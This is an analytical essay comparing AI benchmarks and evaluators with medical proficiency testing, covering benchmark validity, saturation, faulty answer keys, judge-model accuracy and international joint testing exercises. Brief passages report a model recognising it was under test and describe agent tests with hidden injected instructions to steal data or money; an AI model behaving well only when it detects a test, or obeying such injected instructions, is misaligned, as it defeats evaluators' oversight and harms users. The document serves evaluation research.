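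Laboratories' scores improve with experience. In CAP's programmes, they rose fastest during a laboratory's first three or four years and more slowly afterwards. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the forms or from better sample materials, neither of which helps patients. Weak laboratories may also stop offering a test they keep failing. That raises the average score without improving any laboratory, although patients benefit if a better laboratory takes over the work.

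There is also evidence that laboratories fix the faults behind their failures. In one CAP study, laboratory directors investigated repeated failures and, in half of the investigations, found and corrected a technical problem, such as a faulty instrument or method. They blamed the survey's format or materials for only 4.4 per cent of the failures. Correcting a faulty instrument should also help patients, since the fault would affect their results too. Boone and colleagues found that visits by trained staff with carefully checked samples could be very effective in tracing errors at laboratories with poor scores.

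Proficiency testing can also influence which tests laboratories buy. Published scores probably had this effect for malaria tests. Peterson and colleagues report that laboratory managers use proficiency testing results to compare methods. Methods that give inconsistent or biased results tend to lose customers unless the manufacturer improves them.

A stronger study would send blind samples to similar laboratories, some in a scheme and some not. American laboratories that perform only the simplest tests could serve as a comparison group, because the law does not require them to take part. This exemption is controversial. It covers the common blood glucose test, and a wrong result could lead a doctor to give or withhold diabetes medicine by mistake.

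## Do AI benchmarks measure anything as stable as a diagnostic test does?

Laboratories in a proficiency testing scheme may report different results, but they agree on the quantity they are trying to measure, called the measurand. For a viral load test, the measurand is the concentration of a virus's genetic material in the patient's blood. That concentration exists whether or not anybody measures it. An AI benchmark also produces a number, but it is often harder to say what that number measures.

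GSM8K, a widely used set of school math word problems, is a fairly good example of a benchmark that measures something stable. The model gives a short answer to each problem, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", the paper that introduced GSM8K, also calls the problems useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", which is a broader claim. A model that reasons well can still lose points by misreading a question or making an arithmetic mistake, and similar problems in the training data can raise the score of a model that reasons badly.

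**Construct validity** is how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judged GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly valid for logical reasoning. They also reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Safety benchmarks often had this problem, because people disagree about what counts as "harmless". Only 53 per cent of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These figures are rough, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

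Diagnostic testing has had similar trouble. For example, the term "antibodies to SARS-CoV-2" covers several measurands. About 61 per cent of the benchmarks in the review likewise target abilities made up of several other abilities.

### A chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on its public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, this model beat all the leading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers, so a top score on ReXVQA does not show that a model can read an X-ray.

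Laboratories look for this kind of fault by running a blank, a sample without the substance they want to measure. Asadi and colleagues did the equivalent by testing four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual scores on average. Part of that is luck, since one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions and random guessing would get about half of them right. Asadi and colleagues point out that the result does not mean the models ignore images when they have them.

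They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks, and the models' ranking changed on two of them. The method also removes many sound questions, because with four options per question, at least one of three models guessing at random would be right on 58 per cent of them (1 − 0.75³). *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends looking for such shortcuts before release by training a model on the text of the test questions. Removing the questions this exposed from one benchmark cut a model's score without images from 44.7 to 32.0 per cent.

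### Models and benchmarks that change

An AI model can change after a test, and so can its scaffold, the software around it that lets it do things like open files and run programs. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the usual idea of reliable measurement assumes the object stays the same between readings, whereas an AI system can change in ways outsiders can't directly observe. Perrier argues this in principle and gives no measured example.

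Benchmark scores are hard to compare when model names are inconsistent or the test setup changes. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found the same model under names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of programming tasks, notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the software through which a model attempts the tasks. A higher score after that date could come from a better model or from the better scaffold.

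Diagnostic kits change too. AI evaluators could list exact versions and assess changes, as WHO does for kits. This would work only if developers disclosed their changes.

Benchmarks also get new versions. When WHO replaced its SARS-CoV-2 RNA standard, it needed only one conversion factor to keep the same unit. Costa (2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*) tried to link two versions of a benchmark from the evaluator METR that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. Among seven systems tested on both versions, each doubling of the estimated task length on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a single conversion factor would be wrong somewhere on the scale. Seven systems is a small sample, and Costa calculates that detecting a deviation half as large would take about 31.

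### When the best models all score the same

A benchmark is **saturated** when the best models score close to its ceiling and chance could explain the differences between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks with an index:

saturation = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

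The index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation, if the gap is half its standard error, and falls to 0.02 if the gap is twice its standard error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. About 43 per cent of those released in the previous two years were already saturated.

The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with *n* questions had only √*n*. A benchmark with 10,000 questions then counts as having 100, and scores of 92 and 90 per cent look almost the same, although using all 10,000 would clearly separate them. When they used the real number of questions, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the count.

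The highest score a model can fairly get on a benchmark may also be well below 100 per cent. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and a model passes one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82. One problem's tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark 18 months after publishing it.

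Saturation of a valid benchmark may simply mean that the best models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues stress. In the last round of the malaria programme, most products did well, and buyers could still use the panel to reject the rest. A saturated benchmark can likewise screen out weaker models, but it cannot rank the best ones or show how far their abilities extend.

### Instructions and intended use

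Malaria kits gave better results with a longer waiting time. AI scores also depend on the tester's method, especially on **elicitation**, the work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower if they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than if they gave it the same questions without comment.

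A diagnostic test kit comes with instructions that every user should follow. AI models come with no such instructions for testing, so evaluators choose their own settings and may get different results. Fixing and publishing the settings would help, but when Reuel and colleagues grouped results by model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Fixed settings can also distort results: a limit on computing time, for instance, can understate what some models can do and change how models rank.

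WHO also judges a test against its intended use, such as screening blood donors. A general-purpose model can be used both to draft letters and to interpret scans. Even within medicine, the uses differ a lot. For *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), three clinicians rated several benchmarks on ten features, including how much reasoning and visual detail each required. Questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* ranked high on both, while another benchmark mainly tested the ability to locate things in an image. Evaluators can test a model for each use separately, just as a diagnostic test's predictive value has to be worked out for each population, but the number of evaluations then grows with the number of uses.

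### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark's answer key serves the same purpose as a diagnostic test's reference method. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six physics benchmarks. In three that drew on existing exercises and exams, they examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. They attributed only four to the model and the rest to faulty questions, wrong answer keys or bad grading. One automatic grader gave no marks for *P*/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent √6*P*/18.

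On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after the review. The second score covers only the 116 of 202 questions that the team kept. The physicists looked for flaws only among questions that the model had failed in every attempt, so a faulty question that favoured it would have stayed in. Dropping 86 questions that a model always fails would by itself raise a score of 47.3 per cent to 82 per cent. That is legitimate if the questions were faulty, but it makes the corrected score somewhat generous. The comparison is cleaner for a benchmark on the physics of solids and liquids, where the team kept 49 of the 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs, and the score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent.

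Medical answer keys have similar faults. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compared a benchmark of medical calculations with physicians' answers to 50 questions. The original key differed from the physicians' answers by 72.7 per cent on average, and a recomputed key differed by 20.1 per cent.

Experts can correct a wrong calculation, but they sometimes disagree about the right answer. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, uses physicians' judgements of whether a model's reply to a health question meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. This need not rule out measurement, since the syphilis conferences also used unreliable clinical diagnoses, and a benchmark can report the disagreement alongside the score. But when physicians disagree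 on about a fifth of the answers, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

### Do scores carry over to real tasks?

The closest technical parallel in diagnostics is commutability. A reference material is commutable if it behaves like patients' samples across different tests. Models may all do worse on real tasks than on the benchmark, but the benchmark comparison between them is misleading if some drop much more than others.

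Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring this in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They used MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. For each question, they found ten notes in a hospital's records in which a physician had settled on the drug or diagnosis that was the question's correct answer. They tested seven models on both the questions and the notes.

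| Model | Correct on MedQA | Correct on hospital cases | Hospital score divided by MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 0.89 |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 0.63 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 0.61 |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 0.39 |

If MedQA were commutable for these models, the last column would be about the same for all of them, like the ratio *p*/*s* for two laboratories, but it varies more than twofold. The correlation between the two scores is practically zero for these seven models (−0.06), though Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. They also checked whether models did better on patients who matched the MedQA questions they had answered correctly. GPT-4 was right for 29 per cent of those patients, compared with 28 per cent overall.

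The study has weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, although excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation only to about 0.2. MedQA is multiple choice and the hospital cases were not, which probably explains much of the general drop. Two patients with the same diagnosis can also be very different cases. All the models are now old, so we can't infer from the figures how well current models would do in a hospital. The study still shows that models can rank differently on hospital cases than on an exam.

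A smaller change to the questions can have a similar effect. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a test of six models on 68 medical questions in which "none of the other answers" replaced the correct option. Two of the models had each answered 63 of the original questions correctly, but on the altered versions one got 57 right and the other 40. The new option may be confusing in itself, but it lowered one model's score far more than the other's.

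Scores may also fail to carry over to ordinary use because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, OpenAI found that the model's written reasoning included "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The problem description did not mention the feature that the tests required, but the model added it using what it had learned about the software in training. Laboratories measuring lead in blood likewise did worse when they did not know that a sample was a test. For AI, the concern is greatest in safety testing, because a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass and could still cause harm in use. The obvious remedy is again to disguise the test, which requires tasks that look like ordinary work.

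### A science of measurement, or more attention to context?

Perrier thinks AI evaluation needs a formal theory that draws on metrology, the science of measurement, and on psychology's methods for measuring traits that nobody can observe directly. Part of the proposal, which is so far an outline, is to establish when a number is justified. Before scoring AI systems for capability, researchers would have to show that the relation "at least as capable as" puts the systems in a consistent order. In the study by Alaa and colleagues, PMY MedLlama came first on MedQA but Llama 3 came first on the hospital cases, a difference that a single number for medical ability would hide.

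*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a working system, with 18 scales for the demands that a question makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. Each scale starts at 0 and has no upper limit, so in principle it cannot saturate. An AI model rated more than 16,000 questions from 63 tasks by following written descriptions of each level. The team estimates a tested model's ability on the same scales from the questions it gets right. If a question demands level 4 in reasoning and the model's ability is level 2, the method predicts that the model will fail.

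For 15 models, these profiles predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives the team tried. The ratings also showed that many benchmarks require abilities they are not supposed to test, or lack questions at some levels of the ability they are supposed to test. But the scales are not based on a physical standard. They depend on written descriptions and on the AI model that applies them, so using a different model could shift the scale.

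Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks can show whether a model's immediate output is accurate, but not what happens when people rely on it at work or in a clinic. A nurse might ignore a correct answer, or trust a wrong one because it sounds confident. They want evaluators to work out with the people affected what matters in a given setting, then study the system in regular use there. They do not oppose metrology, and five of them work at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute.

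Medicine needs both kinds of evidence. A viral load result in International Units means the same in any country, but only a study of patients can show whether measuring it improves their treatment. The objection from context is strongest against a score meant to settle both questions. It is weaker against scales like those of Zhou and colleagues, if a model's profile predicts how it will do in real settings. Their predictions were for benchmark questions, so they don't show whether it does. A harder test would be to predict each model's results on hospital cases like those of Alaa and colleagues before running it on them.

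## Do different AI evaluators get the same result from the same model?

Even a sound benchmark can give different scores when different organisations run it. In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore looked for such differences by running the same benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The three institutes belonged to a group of government bodies now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its joint exercises were, in effect, the first international laboratory comparisons for AI.

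### Three institutes, one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was called until December 2025, published these scores from the pilot, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the same model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how long the model was allowed to reason and how the software picked out its final answer. After Singapore's correction, about 83 more of the 1,319 test answers were marked right.

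Unlike laboratories in a proficiency test, the institutes were free to confer, since they wanted to learn about the testing process. Singapore's 96.2 is therefore not an independent result, and the original 89.9 is better evidence of what an institute working alone might have published. Teams also tend to look for bugs when their scores disagree, so they could easily miss an error that all three had made. The institutes discussed registering their plans in advance next time.

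The evaluators deliberately tested the model differently on SQuAD2.0. Some of the benchmark's questions have no answer in the passage, and a model should recognise this instead of inventing an answer. Singapore gave the model four examples and basic instructions, and the UK gave only basic instructions. The US gave no examples, but it had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's.

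### What the plus-or-minus figures left out

The Network did not define its plus-or-minus figures, but they match one standard error calculated from the number of questions. For the US result on GSM8K, the standard error is √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319), or 0.5 percentage points. The same formula gives 0.4 and 0.3 for the UK and US results on SQuAD2.0, which has 11,873 questions in its public test set. The figures therefore estimate how much a score might change with a different selection of similar questions.

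Combining the two SQuAD2.0 figures gives √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 points. The UK and US results differed by 9.4 points, about 19 times that figure. The normalised error uses 95 per cent margins, which are about twice as wide, so it would be about 9, far above the limit of 1.

The institutes' margins left out the uncertainty from the choice of protocol, meaning the prompts, settings and scoring. The standard deviation of the three SQuAD2.0 scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the figures the institutes stated. If the UK and the US had each included that much uncertainty, their normalised error would have been about 0.7, which officially counts as agreement. This is unsurprising, because the 4.7 points were calculated from their own disagreement. With that much uncertainty, each score would have had a margin of about nine points either way, too wide for most comparisons between models.

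A better remedy depends on what the evaluators want to measure. They could define a benchmark score by a fixed prompt and settings, much as an agreed procedure defines enzyme activity. The three institutes should then get nearly the same score. But an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities usually wants to know what a model can do when someone prompts it well. For that purpose, the US score is probably the most informative of the three, and a low score from a weak prompt resembles a false negative.

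### Marking answers in ten languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether two smaller open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded acceptably to risky requests in ten languages. The requests concerned privacy, crime and copyright, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computer set-ups. The institutes mostly marked responses that Singapore had collected. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

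On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and the models were weakest at resisting trick instructions.

A third AI model marked the same responses. Institutes often use such a **judge model** because human marking is slow and expensive. Its marks differed from the human annotators' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge model accepted a response that opened with a warning but still gave the harmful information.

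These disagreement rates can make a judge model look better than it is. Vij and colleagues published enough detail on one set of 400 Japanese prompts to calculate the judge model's sensitivity, using the human verdict as the reference method.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that people judged unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| ...that the judge model also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Sensitivity of the judge model | 51% | 37% |
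| Acceptable responses that it rejected | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
| Disagreement on acceptability | 10% | 5% |

The judge model agreed with people on 95 per cent of the second model's responses but missed nearly two thirds of the unacceptable ones. Its perfect specificity may also be inflated, because the annotators could see its verdicts and may have been swayed by them.

The human verdicts were an imperfect reference method. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. French and English annotators disagreed about whether similar responses contained enough detail to help someone break the law. The right verdict could also depend on the country. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team marking the Cantonese responses noted that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

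### Testing agents

The third exercise moved on to agents, AI systems that plan and take actions with software tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced it on 17 July 2025 in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published the full report as *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

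One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The larger of the two models passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller passed 23 per cent.

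These figures mix safety with competence, since an agent could fail an innocent task by using a tool wrongly. Incompetence could also raise a score. The smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information, but the Canadian team that marked the Farsi responses thought it was just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

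Two judge models and human annotators marked the agents' work, and this time the organisers kept the models' verdicts off the annotators' marking sheets. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports average disagreement rates of about 23 and 28 per cent between the judge models and the annotators. The judge models classified one task as innocent although it asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. They also sometimes passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which the annotators counted as a failure. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin both models were stricter.

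Human annotators also handled unclear cases differently. Some chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. The larger model's English pass rate is 57.1 per cent in the Canadian analysis but 60 per cent in the French one, perhaps because the two teams excluded different cases.

The other part of the exercise tested two open models, E and F, on cybersecurity puzzles. Institutes from the UK, the European Union and Australia first ran the tests with common settings to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each then changed different settings. Changing the prompt lowered average scores by less than six points, with no clear effect in the statistical analysis. The pilot's result was very different, so evaluators can't assume that a prompt's effect on one model and benchmark will carry over to another.

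Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, mattered for only one of the models. On one benchmark, Model E's score fell by 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F's score changed little, possibly because its other settings already limited the randomness. The summary of findings in the full report wrongly attributes the decline to Model F, as does UK AISI's summary. Checking only the evaluators' scores would not catch an error like this.

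Faults in the tests also lowered scores. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the testing environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. Seah and colleagues noted that the puzzles could still be solved in other ways, so removing all these failures could make the models look too good.

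### What the 2026 guidance standardises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for independent evaluators that run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. It recommends that they decide what they want to measure, check that the benchmark measures it, run each question several times and report the uncertainty. It also recommends keeping full logs, recording the exact model and settings, and comparing judge models' scores with people's on a sample of answers.

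The Network wants evaluators to score all models in the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings to suit the purpose. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guidance and still get results that differ as much as the UK's and US's did on SQuAD2.0, though readers would at least be able to see why.

Evaluators who refine their prompts should use one set of questions for refining and report the score on another. The Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for refining and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This prevents evaluators from tailoring prompts to the questions used for the final score, but the score is less precise because it is based on fewer questions. If the US institute had scored only a fifth of GSM8K's problems, its standard error would have risen from 0.5 to about 1.1 points.

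The Network also recommends trying a few questions first to check that results are broadly in line with the developer's or other published scores. This can reveal a damaged copy of the model, but a few questions are a weak check. A model that normally gets 90 per cent right will answer five in a row correctly 59 per cent of the time, and a damaged copy that gets 80 per cent right will do so 33 per cent of the time. Comparing scores could also make evaluators less independent, if they search for mistakes only when their score differs from the developer's.

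The guidance does not cover how to interpret results or build new tests, and it sets no limit on how far apart two evaluators' scores may be. It also excludes tests of agents and of safeguards, which were the subjects of the second and third exercises. The Network plans to work on agents next.

Much of the document builds on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting results. It focuses on what models can do, but many of its practices also apply to other properties. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from researchers at Princeton University, urged NIST to make reliability an objective of evaluation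 in its own right because accuracy alone is not enough.

For a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model to separate the sources of variation in their scores, including question difficulty. The same approach could estimate how much variation comes from the evaluator, but only if several evaluators tested the same models.

Neither document is a substitute for checking evaluators' results, as WHO does for laboratories when it asks for their proficiency testing results.

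### How an AI proficiency round could work

The joint exercises already contain many elements of a proficiency round. An organiser could combine these elements into a three-part round, with each part aimed at a different source of error.

| What every evaluator does | What a poor result suggests | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the same recorded responses | Poor marking | Australia, Japan and Korea rechecked Singapore's marking of English responses in the third exercise |
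| Runs the same model with fixed prompts and settings | A software fault, or a problem with how it hosts the model | Singapore and the US used the same worked examples for GSM8K |
| Tests the same model with its own methods | Weak elicitation | The three institutes used different prompts for SQuAD2.0 |

The organiser would give every evaluator identical files for a frozen model, as Llama's public release did for the pilot. Results could still differ, because evaluators may compress the model or run it on different software, and its answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. The organiser would therefore run the model repeatedly in advance to measure how much its scores vary from run to run, much as organisers of medical schemes measure several vials from a batch.

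**Known answers.** For the recorded responses, a panel of experts would agree on the verdicts beforehand and leave out cases like *The Waste Land* unless the instructions specified a country. For the fixed test, the organiser's own repeated runs could supply the assigned value. The third part is harder because nobody knows the most a model can do. One option is to train a model to show a certain skill only when prompted in certain ways. The organiser would then know the model had the skill and could see which evaluators found it.

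**Planted faults.** The organiser would hide faults in some of the logs, such as a missing file, an answer cut short or a model that cheated by finding the solution online. Evaluators would score well if they found the faults without flagging sound logs. Such faults occurred naturally in the third exercise, but the institutes could not know how many they had missed. Twenty planted faults would give only a rough measure, because an evaluator that finds 80 per cent of faults on average would usually find between 13 and 19 of the 20.

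**Blind repeats.** Some responses would appear twice under different labels, and evaluators could receive the same model under two names. Clearly different scores for the two copies would reveal a problem with the evaluator, even if its average was right. In the second exercise, Singapore repeated some runs to check consistency, three times in English and twice in Japanese, but knew they were repeats.

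The organiser would score each evaluator's first result and publish the score with any corrections beside it. If the assigned value for Llama on GSM8K were 96.3 per cent and the organiser allowed a standard deviation of one percentage point, the US would have a z-score of 0.1, the UK −1.5 and Singapore −6.4. Only Singapore would then need to investigate. The pilot published each institute's scores this way, including Singapore's original score.

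Three participants are too few for a regular scheme, and not every institute runs models itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten Network members in three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Canada and Kenya had no documented role in running them in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. A proficiency round would reveal little about members that only translate or mark responses, so its organisers would need to give those members access to the models or also recruit private evaluators. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the third.

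PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a newer NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen before. The programme is closer to WHO's performance evaluation than to proficiency testing, because it checks models rather than evaluators.

Evaluators would also know that a proficiency round was a test and might take more care than usual, as some medical laboratories do. To avoid this, a developer could commission what looks like an ordinary evaluation of a model whose faults the organiser already knows. This would need the developer's cooperation, and the evaluator might still recognise the model.

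Comparing evaluators during real work may be easier to arrange. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks AI companies to let several independent organisations work inside them and report where their conclusions differ. Such reports would show how often evaluators disagree about the newest models but, like Phelps's parcels of blood, could not show which evaluators were right.

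## What have shared benchmarks for medical AI achieved?

When two evaluators disagree about an AI model, they need the right answer to settle the matter, and in medicine they can often get it. If software flags possible tuberculosis on a chest X-ray, a laboratory can test the patient's sputum to check. Medical AI therefore looked like a promising place to start shared testing, and several organisations have tried it since 2018.

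### The Focus Group's plan

In July 2018 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards, set up a Focus Group on AI for Health in partnership with WHO. Anyone could join for free. According to ITU's *Onboarding document*, the group's goals were to write guidelines for evaluating medical AI anywhere in the world and to build a platform that tested AI systems independently of their developers.

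Members divided the work by medical subject, eventually forming 24 topic groups for tasks as different as detecting malaria, identifying snakes and predicting falls among elderly people. Competing companies worked in the same group. Separate working groups dealt with issues the tasks shared, such as ethics, regulation and clinical evaluation.

The core of the plan was a hidden test set for every task. ITU's *Data requirements* (2023) and ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023) describe how a test would work:

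1. A hospital or other trusted source donates data, such as eye photographs with their diagnoses.
2. The organisers may publish some of the data so that developers can see the format. They keep the rest secret.
3. A developer trains a model elsewhere and submits the finished model to the platform.
4. The platform runs the model on the secret data and calculates its scores.

A company doesn't have to reveal how its model works. The specification recommends packaging each model with the software it needs, because a model may give different results on different hardware. It also warns that a competitor can infer something about the hidden data by probing the scoring cleverly enough.

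The rules for donors were demanding. A donor had to say who had collected and labelled the data, and an independent specialist had to check the labels. Patient data needed the patients' written consent and, where applicable, approval from an ethics committee. The donor also had to list everyone who had seen or would later see the secret part, and describe the collection in enough detail for other institutions to gather more data the same way. That would have let the organisers refill a test set, as the malaria programme refilled its panel of blood samples.

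ITU also points out that in medical AI, the organisations with the best data are often developers themselves. The malaria programme never had this problem, because the makers of malaria kits did not supply the blood. Developers tested on their own data already know the answers, but they have little reason to donate data if they are barred from the benchmark. Testing each developer only on the others' data would be a compromise, but a donor could then lower every rival's score, and leave its own unchanged, by handing over blurred images or wrong labels. ITU leaves each topic group to deal with this. An independent check of the labels would catch the crudest sabotage, but it would not stop a donor from picking its most difficult genuine cases.

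### What the group built

The Focus Group closed on 30 September 2023. Its final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, lists 19 full meetings, 36 completed documents and a cloud platform described as a proof of concept. The summary of results includes no rankings or scores for AI systems.

More than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals from five continents worked on the platform's software, according to the group's code page, FG-AI4H. The software had components for storing and labelling data, training models without moving the data, evaluating models, and reporting the results.

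The group tried out its procedures in "trial audits", which checked technical, clinical, ethical and regulatory requirements. The first round, in December 2020, covered three AI models, the only count of tested systems that ITU gives. A second round began in September 2021, and nine topic groups took part in trial audits in all. The purpose of the audits was to teach the groups how to audit and to publish the methods, so a buyer could not have used the audits to choose between products.

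The eye-disease group was still far from a finished benchmark when its work ended. It had registered on the platform and had set up and taken part in a text-based practice challenge, but it had not run any image models. ITU lists "obtaining an undisclosed test data set" among the remaining tasks. The group on disease outbreaks planned to predict diarrhoeal disease in eThekwini, South Africa, from health, water and satellite data. When it submitted its final document, it was still simulating data, and lawyers had not yet cleared even the simulated data for sharing.

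### Why most of the output was documents

Part of the explanation is that an ITU focus group prepares material for the committees that write technical standards. According to the onboarding document, this one worked mainly by producing documents. Members submitted papers to meetings, discussed them and adopted some as output. A topic group could therefore do everything expected of it without testing anything. Even the written output was uneven, as the list of publications in ITU's *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* includes topic descriptions from only 15 of the 24 groups.

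Obtaining data was probably the harder obstacle. Writing rules for donated data is much easier than getting it, and each of the 24 tasks needed its own patients, labels, permissions and scoring. The malaria programme, by contrast, dealt with one disease and a few parasite proteins, and had a CDC laboratory to do the testing. The Focus Group relied heavily on volunteers, and ITU says two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, made possible both the platform and the attendance of people from poorer countries.

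ITU says it took time to build the community and define the problems. That is fair, and the group's documents had some value. WHO published several, and others went to ITU's standards committee. But the field moved faster than the group did. Large language models became popular just as the group was closing, and ITU acknowledges that the group did not address them.

### The successor

ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health in July 2023 to continue the work. At its first meeting, in Riyadh, members decided to revive some of the old groups, subject to approval by the initiative's steering committee. ITU reported that this approval was still pending.

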